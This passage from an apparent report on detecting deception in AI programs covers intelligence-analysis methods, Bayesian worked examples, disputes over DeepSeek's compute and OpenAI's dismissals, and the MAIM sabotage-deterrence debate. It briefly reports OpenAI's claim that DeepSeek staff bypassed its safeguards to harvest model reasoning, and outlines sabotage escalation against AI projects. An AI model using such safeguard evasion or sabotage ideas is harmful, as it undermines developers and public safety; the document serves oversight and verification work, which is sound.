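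Cost accounting means adding up what the other side lost through a source's disclosures. Nosenko told the CIA about microphones in the American embassy in Moscow and provided leads to Soviet agents in the West. Heavy losses are good evidence that a source is honest, just as damaging admissions are good evidence that a company is. But it is hard to know what the secrets were worth to the other side, and Golitsyn had already endangered some of those Nosenko revealed. An engineer who reveals that the company's latest training run failed has harmed it, while one who only lists data centres that satellites have already photographed has not.

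Under the prediction approach, each side says in advance what should happen if it is right. If the KGB had sent Nosenko, some later KGB defectors ought to have known about the operation, but those who discussed him generally described a real traitor. Testing predictions can show that a theory is wrong, but it is slow, and a determined believer can save the theory by declaring the later defectors false as well. Tennent Bagley, who had handled Nosenko for the CIA, still argued in a 2007 book that Nosenko was a plant. In the engineer's case, the panel might predict that in the next two months the company will not release a much better model that would have taken a year to build. A release would show that the engineer was wrong or lying, but the panel would learn little if there was no release, because the company could be keeping the model back.

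Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine and that analysts should use all five approaches together. Even proof that Nosenko was genuine would not have settled the question about Oswald, because a genuine defector can repeat a falsehood his superiors told him. Similarly, an honest engineer may never have heard of a model that only 40 colleagues know about.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Insiders must also be willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

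The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

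Both sides have direct knowledge and a strong interest in being believed. Dismissed employees want to defend their reputations, and a company under government scrutiny does not want to appear to punish criticism. Both accounts may also be true, since someone can break a disclosure rule while doing what they sincerely consider their job. To judge the accounts, an assessor would need the wording of the rules, the messages, and some idea of how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information.

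The dispute may affect what other employees say, whether or not the panel resolves it. Suppose 40 people know about a hidden model, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of telling the panel in a given year. The chance that at least one will do so is 55 per cent, so a year of silence lowers a 10 per cent suspicion to about 5 per cent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5 per cent, the chance of hearing from anyone falls to 18 per cent, and a year of silence lowers the suspicion only to about 8 per cent.

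### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. Many people read that DeepSeek had built it for less than $6 million, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. In the same passage, DeepSeek said the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. In a later paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. In material published with that paper,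 the company acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory work.

Anyone can check whether the chip time is physically possible. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each piece of text it processes. Outsiders can confirm this because DeepSeek published the model. The company says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which outsiders have to take on trust. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece:

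6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage. The H800's maximum is about 990 trillion at standard precision, and twice that at the lower precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. The claim therefore implies that the chips ran at between 17 and 35 per cent of their maximum, which is believable. A claim of 300,000 chip-hours would have been impossible, because the chips would have had to run faster than their maximum at either precision.

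The arithmetic cannot show which chips DeepSeek used, because the H100 calculates as fast as the H800. The H800 has slower connections to other chips, and the technical report describes a lot of engineering to get around this. A team with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do that work, so it is moderate evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, as it stated.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to far more hardware:

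| Chip | Estimated number | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Legal to sell to China until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Restricted since 2022 |

SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. That figure and the $5.6 million can both be correct, because a company can own 60,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them, but commentators often treat them as contradictory.

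The House committee said in April 2025 that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. Its numbers came from SemiAnalysis, so the two count as one source. "Currently" refers to the rules in April 2025, and DeepSeek could have obtained most of those chips before the restrictions applied. Even if the estimate is right, only the 10,000 H100s it includes would clearly point to a breach, and some of those might have been rented abroad.

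In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around US export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully bought H800s. In February 2026 another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow it to have, and would probably remove technical signs that it had used them.

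The officials may have had excellent intelligence, but they were anonymous and did not publish it. Their government had a reason to defend its export controls, just as Nvidia had a reason to deny that the controls had failed. If outsiders later find no trace of Blackwell chips, that will not confirm the official's account, because they would also find none if DeepSeek had trained the model on other chips.

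The source of some of V3 and R1's ability is also disputed. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to collect its models' reasoning, which can make training a new model cheaper. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, but it also has direct access to the best evidence, the account records. It also cited similar phrasing in the two companies' models, which is weaker evidence because the web contains a lot of text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has said that V3's training data included web pages with such text, but that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's output at that stage.

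Independent tests can show how good the models are, but not what the training cost. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reported in September 2025 that the best American model it tested solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Because the Commerce Department also enforces the chip controls, a panel should repeat the comparison itself. It can do so because the model is free to download.

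By December 2026 DeepSeek no longer had the best downloadable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka ranked another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, first and calculated that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

The $5.6 million figure is therefore probably close to the true cost of the one training run it describes, but many readers mistook it for the cost of the whole program. DeepSeek may have welcomed the mistake, though it had stated next to the figure that it covered only that run. DeepSeek's total stock of chips is much less certain, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether it used smuggled ones.

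### Two statements from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to *Decrypt*'s article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

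Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. *The News International* reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

A suspicious reader might conclude that DeepMind played down AI's role to calm regulators and then exaggerated it to impress investors. There are several innocent explanations:

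- AI could be a major factor without producing a speed-up. Suppose the index has risen by 10 points a quarter for years, but the easy improvements are running out and researchers alone would now manage only 6. If AI supplies the other 4, the trend stays the same and AI accounts for 40 per cent of the gain.
- The October report looked back over past data, while Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind.
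- The interview also concerned faster releases. A laboratory can release models more often without their abilities growing any faster.
- "Recursive self-improvement" can mean AI that designs its successor alone, or AI that writes code under human direction. The 88 per cent figure fits the second meaning comfortably.
- The people who wrote the report and the person who gave the interview may sincerely disagree.
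- A spoken answer is usually less careful than a written report, and a news summary may have made it sound stronger.

Both statements were public, so regulators and investors could each read the statement supposedly meant for the other. That makes a deliberate double message less attractive, though not impossible. The panel should get the full interview and the dates the index covers. It could then ask the report's writers and Kavukcuoglu separately how much lower the latest score would have been without AI's help. If both say about 40 per cent, the statements differ only in wording. If one says 5 per cent and the other 60, the disagreement is real, and the panel can ask to see the calculations.

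### Experienced auditors and four frauds

Even professionals find it easier to notice an incongruity than to work out what it means. Paul Johnson and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Cognitive Science* in 2001. They asked 24 auditors, all partners in international accounting firms, to review four cases describing real companies. The auditors did not know that all four companies had committed financial fraud.

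Many of the auditors missed the manipulation, but a few detected it consistently. Johnson and colleagues thought work experience could not explain the difference, because an individual auditor rarely encounters fraud. In their account, the successful auditors interpreted inconsistencies by considering what the managers wanted and what they could do to get it. The researchers wrote a computer program that reasoned this way, and it detected the frauds in the same cases.

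Drawing partly on this work, Stech and Elsässer describe four points at which analysts go wrong. They may overlook the anomaly. They may notice it but blame a gap in collection or a processing error. They may accept that it is odd but not consider deception. Or they may suspect deception but not connect it to the adversary's goals. A panel that has missed a deception can use this list to find where its reasoning failed.

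Skill at deceiving is probably a poor guide to who will be good at detecting deception. In *Deception Recognition*, a US Naval War College paper, McPherson (2010) recommended that military commanders keep a small, specially trained team to look for deception, and noted that there was no known correlation between planning deceptions well and analysing them well. A panel could instead test its members on old cases for which the answer is known.

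Those cases should include honest companies. Every company in Johnson and colleagues' experiment was guilty, so an auditor who called every file fraudulent would have got a perfect score. Suppose that 10 of every 100 companies are deceiving the panel. An assessor who catches 80 per cent of the deceivers but also suspects 20 per cent of the honest companies will suspect 26 companies and be right about 8. A more cautious assessor, who catches 50 per cent of the deceivers and suspects 5 per cent of the honest companies, will suspect nine or ten and be right about 5. In the experiment, the first assessor would have scored much higher than the second.

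## Weigh deception against the other explanations

The four checklists leave a panel with partial answers. It may know that a state has a motive to look stronger, once exaggerated its output, and has reported two figures that do not match. To reach a judgement, the panel has to ask how well each possible explanation accounts for all these findings. It should list the explanations before it weighs any evidence, because someone who starts out suspecting deception will usually find support for it. Honest programs produce much of the same evidence as deceptive ones.

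### List the explanations first

Suppose a panel receives a document that seems to come from inside a state's AI program. It describes a computing cluster much larger than any the state has declared. The panel will quickly think of two explanations: someone has leaked a real secret, or the state has planted the document to look stronger than it is. There are at least four others:

- The document describes a proposal that the ministry never funded, or a translator has turned "planned" into "installed".
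- A provincial official has inflated a small project to impress the national government.
- The cluster exists but belongs to a cloud company that serves shops and banks, and keeps its chip count from competitors.
- A broker has forged the document to sell it.

Error, boasting by subordinates and ordinary commercial secrecy belong on every list of possible explanations. Heuer, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, named other causes that people overlook when they interpret a foreign government's behaviour. Officials may carry out orders badly, departments may bargain with one another, and staff may follow a routine in circumstances it does not suit.

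People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, which is why Heuer recommended brainstorming across disciplines. A chip engineer, an accountant and a former civil servant from the country being studied would probably each suggest something the others had missed. Heuer suggested grouping the hypotheses if there were more than seven, because he thought a longer list might be unmanageable.

### Compare all of them with all the evidence

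*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes an eight-step method of the same name. The analyst lists the hypotheses, then the relevant evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing. The analyst then makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well because they don't help to choose between them, as a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The analyst then tries to disprove each hypothesis, and the one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely. The last three steps are to check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong, to report how likely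 every hypothesis is, and to name future events that would show the judgement to be mistaken.

Heuer thought deception should stay on the list of possible explanations at least until a systematic search had found no sign of it. He also suggested marking how easily someone could conceal or fake each item of evidence.

Counting the evidence against each hypothesis can favour one that explains almost nothing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items of evidence. One hypothesis fits four of them very well and conflicts strongly with the fifth. Another fits one item moderately, conflicts moderately with one, and has no bearing on the other three. The count favours the second. Heuer did call the count only a rough ranking, and said that the analyst should make the decision rather than leave it to the table.

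Stech and Elsässer worried instead that the method could make analysts easier to deceive. As in their krypton example, an analyst may not ask how often a sign would appear without a weapons program, and a deceiver can exploit this by supplying the sign. Their version of the method therefore adds denial and deception to the hypotheses. It also requires analysts to estimate how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

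They tried this on the intelligence available to the Japanese navy before the Battle of Midway. Japan's planners expected to surprise the Americans, who would then send their carriers to retake the island. Two other hypotheses were that the Americans would stay away, or that they knew the plan and would be waiting in ambush. In a war game that May, the planners had raised the possibility of American carriers on their flank, but they never compared all the evidence with all three hypotheses together.

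Simple marks in a table hardly separated the hypotheses. Of the 18 items of evidence, ten supported an ambush and seven counted against it, while the planners' preferred hypothesis had nine on each side. The modified method gave similar counts. Stech and Elsässer then used probabilities, starting with 70 per cent for the preferred hypothesis and 9 per cent for an ambush. The signs of possible American denial and deception alone raised the probability of an ambush to over 85 per cent, and all the evidence together raised it to 98 per cent.

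Probabilities can have this effect because the strengths of several modest clues multiply. Six independent items, each twice as likely with an ambush as without one, would raise the probability of an ambush from 9 per cent to 86 per cent. If those six were three items each reported twice, the probability would rise only to 44 per cent. Some of the signs on Stech and Elsässer's list do overlap, such as the lack of carrier sightings in the South Pacific after 17 May and the lack of any obvious target for carriers there.

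Stech and Elsässer also chose the probabilities themselves, 62 years after the battle, knowing who had won. One of the 18 items in their table is a Japanese scout's report of American carriers on the morning of the battle, which came too late to help the planners. Their study shows that the method could have pointed to the ambush, but not that Japanese analysts using it in 1942 would have chosen similar probabilities.

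The imitated radio signals show most clearly why deception needs to be among the hypotheses. Genuine signals would have been strong evidence against an ambush. But American commanders preparing an ambush had a strong reason to fake them, so an analyst who considered deception would have given the signals much less weight.

### The leaked document, worked through

The same reasoning applies to the document about the large undeclared cluster. All the numbers in this example are invented.

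The panel first groups its explanations under three hypotheses about the state's program: it is as it appears, it is secretly stronger, or it is weaker than the state makes it look. The panel gives these probabilities of 75, 10 and 15 per cent, based on its work on motives and past conduct. It considers bluff more likely than concealment because the state wants foreign investment and has exaggerated before.

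Next the panel estimates the chance of receiving such a document in each case. If the program is secretly stronger, the panel puts the chance at 20 per cent, because many people would know about a large cluster. If the program is weaker than shown, the chance is also 20 per cent, nearly all of it because the state might plant a document. If the program is as it appears, the chance is only 2 per cent, made up of 0.5 percentage points for an error, 0.8 for a boastful official, 0.5 for a cloud company's unpublished cluster and 0.2 for a forger.

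The panel then looks for physical signs of the cluster. It buys satellite images of the site named in the document and gets electricity data from a neighbouring country that supplies the region. It counts a large unexplained power load and matching cooling equipment as one result.

| | As it appears | Secretly stronger | Weaker than shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the leak | 75 per cent | 10 per cent | 15 per cent |
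| Chance of receiving the document | 2 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| The two multiplied | 1.5 per cent | 2 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Probability after the leak | 23 per cent | 31 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Chance of finding the physical signs | 5 per cent | 30 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Probability if the panel finds them | 10 per cent | 78 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Probability if it looks and does not find them | 25 per cent | 24 per cent | 51 per cent |

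To get the probabilities after the leak, the panel divides each number in the third row by the row's total, 6.5. It then repeats the process for the physical signs, starting from these probabilities.

The leak triples the probability of a secretly stronger program, but bluff is now the most likely explanation. The panel thought the document equally likely under bluff and concealment, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Bluff remains more likely than concealment only because it was more likely before the leak.

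If the panel had not considered bluff, it would have compared only the other two hypotheses and put the probability of a secretly stronger program at 57 per cent instead of 31. Overlooking the innocent explanations and considering only a forger would have been just as serious. The panel would then have put the chance of receiving the document from a program that is as it appears at 0.2 per cent, and the probability that the program is as it appears at about 3 per cent instead of 23.

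Finding the physical signs changes the result much more, because they are ten times as likely with a secretly stronger program as with a bluff. This holds only if the state cannot easily fake them. If a bluffing state might also build an empty hall and run idle machines in it, raising the chance of seeing the signs from 3 per cent to 15, the probability of a secretly stronger program would be 53 per cent and the probability of a bluff 40 per cent.

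An empty search lowers the probability of a secretly stronger program only from 31 to 24 per cent, because the panel would miss a real cluster 70 per cent of the time. The panel should still record the result. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that models for detecting deception performed better when they included what the analyst had looked for and not found.

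The panel's least certain number is probably the chance that a state with a weak program would plant such a document. The next table therefore varies the chance of receiving the document if the program is weak. At 2 per cent, the panel allows for innocent causes but no planting. Each cell gives, in order, the probabilities that the program is as it appears, secretly stronger than shown, and weaker than shown.

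| Chance of the document from a weak program | After the leak | If the signs appear | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 39, 53, 8 | 11, 88, 1 | 46, 45, 9 |
| 10 per cent | 30, 40, 30 | 10, 83, 6 | 33, 33, 34 |
| 20 per cent | 23, 31, 46 | 10, 78, 12 | 25, 24, 51 |
| 40 per cent | 16, 21, 63 | 9, 70, 21 | 16, 16, 67 |

After the leak alone, bluff is more likely than concealment if the chance in the first column is above about 13 per cent. Panel members could reasonably disagree about whether it is. If the physical signs then appear, the disagreement matters little, because the probability of a secretly stronger program is at least 70 per cent in every row. If they do not appear, that probability ranges from 16 to 45 per cent, and the panel would do well to investigate where the document came from, for example by asking how it reached its source and whether it reveals anything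 that a state trying to impress investors would have wanted to keep quiet.

### How a suspicion becomes immune to evidence

Heuer thought that once analysts assume deception, the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation". Suppose one member of the panel is convinced that the hidden cluster exists. If satellite images show cooling equipment, this member takes it as confirmation. If the images show nothing, the member concludes that the state has hidden the cluster well. If the state denies having the cluster, the member dismisses the denial as what a deceiver would say, and if it admits to a smaller one, the member assumes it is giving up a small secret to protect a large one. The argument is hard to answer because each of these explanations could be true.

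If a hidden cluster would show physical signs 30 per cent of the time and an honest program 5 per cent of the time, finding those signs has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a hidden cluster. Not finding them has a ratio of 70 divided by 95, or about 0.74. If one result of a search would raise a suspicion, the other must lower it, even if only slightly.

The convinced member might instead give an empty search a ratio of 1.5, reasoning that it shows how skilful the state is. Five independent empty searches would then raise an initial suspicion of 10 per cent to 46 per cent, whereas the correct ratio would lower it to about 2 per cent.

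A subtler version of this error is to claim that deception fits every observation equally well. Suppose a chip count could fall into any of ten ranges, and whichever range it falls into, the analyst says a deceiver would certainly have reported it. The probabilities under deception then add up to 1,000 per cent across the ten ranges, when they should add up to 100. The likelihood ratio for deception can never fall below 1, so no chip count can reduce the suspicion.

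Even if deception could explain a result, suspicion should fall when an honest program was more likely to produce it. If deception fits all ten ranges equally well, each has a probability of 10 per cent under deception. Suppose an honest program would produce a count in one particular range 60 per cent of the time, and the count falls there. That result is one-sixth as likely under deception as under honesty, which lowers a 10 per cent suspicion of deception to about 2 per cent.

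Analysts can also use suspicion of deception to dismiss evidence against what they already believe. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which pairs of US Army intelligence analysts judged which route an enemy would take. The analysts received 45 reports that supported the two most likely routes equally, yet their confidence in their first choice tended to rise. They gave contrary reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deception. A panel that is sure an AI program is what it appears to be could also dismiss a genuine leak as deception.

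The remedy is to write down, before looking at new evidence, which findings would lower the suspicion and by roughly how much. For example, if a search fails to find the cluster, the panel might plan to compare foreign manufacturers' sales records with the chips it can locate. It might estimate a 25 per cent chance that the records would match if the program were secretly stronger, and a 75 per cent chance otherwise. Before comparing them, it would write that a match should lower the probability of a secretly stronger program from 24 to about 10 per cent, and that a mismatch should raise it to about 49 per cent.

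Someone who does not share the suspicion should keep this note. If unexpected evidence arrives, two members can separately estimate how likely it would be under each explanation before they discuss it. The panel may still change its estimates later for a good reason. For example, it might learn that the site generates its own electricity, so the neighbouring country's data could not have revealed the cluster. That would move the ratio for not finding the power load back towards 1, but it would not make the failure to find it evidence of concealment.

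If nobody can name a result that would lower the panel's suspicion, no result should raise it either. The suspicion may still be correct, but the panel's only basis for it is its starting estimate.

### Whether the method improves judgement

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain have taught the analysis of competing hypotheses for years, but there is little experimental evidence that it makes analysts more accurate. In an early test in 1999, it helped analysts with one problem but not another.

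Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research organisation to judge what caused a 1989 explosion on the American battleship *Iowa*. (They republished the experiment in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.) The participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds, and half filled in Heuer's table as they went. The researchers measured how strongly participants' confidence in a hypothesis correlated with the support they saw for it in the next round of evidence. A high correlation would suggest that participants were interpreting new evidence to suit their existing view.

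| Participants | Correlation with the method | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of intelligence analysis | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experience of intelligence analysis | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The method appeared to help beginners a great deal, but the difference among experienced analysts was small enough to be due to chance. Each of the four groups had only five to seven people, so both results are tentative. The result for beginners may be more relevant to a scientific panel, though, since few of its members will have worked in intelligence.

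*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the experiment with the clearest right answer. Half of the 50 British intelligence analysts who took part were trained in analysis of competing hypotheses and used it, while the rest worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each.

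| What the analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Took account of how useful each item was | 80 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few assumptions | 60 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier judgements | 64 per cent | 100 per cent |

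The method made analysts more careful about individual items but less likely to use base rates, which it gives no instructions for using. An analyst who neglected base rates when assessing deception would ignore how rare deception is among comparable programs. Of the 68 future signs the trained analysts listed, 22 would have supported their conclusion, 19 would have counted against it, and 27 could have done either. A panel that asks for "signs to watch" should make sure some of them would clearly count against its conclusion.

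With about 25 people in each group, the three-point difference between 36 and 33 per cent is very imprecise. The method might have improved accuracy by nearly 30 points or reduced it by more than 20. Only five of the 25 trained analysts chose a hypothesis solely by the evidence against it, as the method requires and as they had been instructed. The experiment is therefore a better test of how people use the method after half a day's training than of the method as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues reply that if the method does not help with a tidy problem, there is little reason to expect it to help with a messy one.

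Later experiments were also discouraging. A British experiment tested the version of the method that the Cabinet Office taught to the country's intelligence community, using a scenario adapted from pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The method did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which information arrived. The possibility that someone was lying had the strongest influence on whether participants thought information credible. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability, and those who used the method did not make more logically consistent judgements. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found no bias towards guilt for the method to correct, and its participants did not apply the method properly.

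Mandel and colleagues found a way to improve the British analysts' judgements that did not involve the table. A captive could belong to only one tribe, so the probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent. On average they added up to 177 per cent among analysts using the method and 154 per cent among the others. The researchers adjusted each analyst's figures as little as possible to make them total 100, then averaged them across the analysts. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61 per cent.

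A panel can do this in a few minutes. Suppose one member assigns probabilities of 30, 40 and 60 per cent to the three hypotheses about the leaked document. These total 130, so the panel subtracts 10 points from each to get 20, 30 and 50. It then averages these with the other members' corrected figures. Members should write down their figures before they discuss them, so that they don't all copy the most confident person. Averaging will not remove an error they all share, such as trusting the same planted document.

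Much of this research provides little evidence about detecting deception. Dhami and colleagues told their analysts that the captive had taken a truth serum, so that they would not have to worry about false information. There is even less evidence on the four deception checklists, and no controlled experiment on them appears to have been published. Johnson and colleagues' study of auditors offers some indirect support for asking what a deceiver wants, but those auditors were not using the checklists. A proper test would give two groups the same mixture of honest and deceptive cases, and give the checklists to only one group. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can say how many more deceptions assessors catch with the checklists, or how many honest subjects they come to suspect because of them.

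## Decide what to report and what to do about a suspicion

A panel has to decide what to do with its estimate, even if the estimate is rough. A 30 per cent chance that a company is hiding a stronger model is a good reason to ask for a meeting but a poor basis for a public accusation, because a mistaken accusation does far more harm than an unnecessary meeting.

### Set a threshold for each action

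Let F be the cost of a false alarm, the harm from acting on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Let M be the cost of a miss, the harm from failing to act on one that turns out to be right. If p is the probability of deception, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and not acting costs p × M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose an unnecessary request for access does 1 unit of harm, mostly in staff time and irritation, and failing to ask a company that is hiding something does 9. The threshold for asking is then a 10 per cent chance that the company is hiding something. If 100 companies each have a 10 per cent chance of hiding a program, asking all of them would on average mean 90 unnecessary requests, which do 90 units of harm. Asking none would miss ten hidden programs, which also does 90 units of harm.

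A false public accusation might do 9 units of harm, because it would damage an honest company, discourage others from cooperating and perhaps lead a rival government to speed up its own program. Withholding a true one might do only 3, because the panel could still ask for access and report what it does not know. The threshold for accusing is then 9/12, or 75 per cent.

| Action | False alarm (F) | Miss (M) | Act above |
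|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same question to every company | 0.1 | 9 | 1 per cent |
| Ask one company for access | 1 | 9 | 10 per cent |
| Publish a wider range and describe the gap | 3 | 7 | 30 per cent |
| Accuse the company publicly | 9 | 3 | 75 per cent |

These figures are illustrative, and only the ratio within each row matters. Panel members need not agree on it exactly. If one thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed one and another thinks five times, their thresholds are 75 and 83 per cent. The first row is a good argument for a standard questionnaire, because a question that goes to everyone implies no suspicion, so the panel needs almost no suspicion to justify asking it.

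In the example of the leaked document, the panel put the probability of a secretly stronger program at 31 per cent after the leak. That was high enough to ask for access and publish a wider range. Finding the power load and cooling equipment raised the probability to 78 per cent, just above the threshold for an accusation. But if there is a one in five chance that a bluffing state would fake those signs, the probability falls to about 72 per cent, below the threshold. A panel should not accuse anyone when such a small change in its assumptions would reverse the decision.

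A panel that believes the probability of a hidden program is 20 per cent should report 20 per cent, even if it dreads missing one. It should allow for that fear when it sets its threshold for acting on a suspicion. Governments that read the report will weigh the consequences of a mistake for themselves, so if the panel has already raised the figure to 40 per cent, their decisions will allow for the same fear twice.

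### When the action is sabotage

Governments can do much more about a suspicion than make a public accusation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival be the only one to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The expectation of sabotage, they argue, should deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

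Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They think this deterrence already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and disrupt. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make the ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

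Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states cannot observe one another's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. A breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can itself provoke a conflict, since information gathered to monitor a rival also helps to copy it.

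Arnold gives an example of each error. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might do nothing because its spies missed a powerful new model design. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage would have good reason to play down its progress. Deterrence could therefore make deception more common when mistakes about it are most dangerous.

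The risk of a false alarm also rises with the number of observers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack if any one rival considers a project an unacceptable risk. If each of five rivals independently had a 5 per cent chance of a serious false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, made a related criticism. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that deterrence needs a red line the other side can monitor. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as an example, but AI companies are automating research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. The argument for inspections is also circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

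MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those within its reach.

This affects the threshold, because M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would do a state 900 units of harm, and attacking the project would do the state 100 units through retaliation and the risk of war, whether or not the suspicion was right. If the attack would certainly stop the project, M is 900 minus 100, or 800, and the threshold is 11 per cent. If the attack would stop the project only one time in three, it would prevent 300 units of harm on average, so M is 300 minus 100, or 200, and the threshold rises to 33 per cent.

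In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race for superintelligence. Without their proposals, frightened states would still spy and might still attack, with fewer ways to signal what they would tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. For example, the United States has never defined which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

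The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but less so about how a state that can see little of what its rival is doing would know when to act, since inspections would come only after deterrence had started to work. Escalating gradually helps, because a mild first step requires less evidence and gives the rival time to explain. MIRI prefers to draw the line earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute. Those are much easier to observe, but limiting them would delay many of AI's benefits.

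How likely any of this is is a matter of opinion. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, Delaney thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The first two figures together give a 42 per cent chance of such a delay. Including the third gives about a 25 per cent chance that the delay happens and the United States backs down, though Delaney describes this as the chance of the delay alone.

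A government might cite a scientific panel's report to justify an attack, so the panel has a strong reason to word its suspicions carefully.

### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

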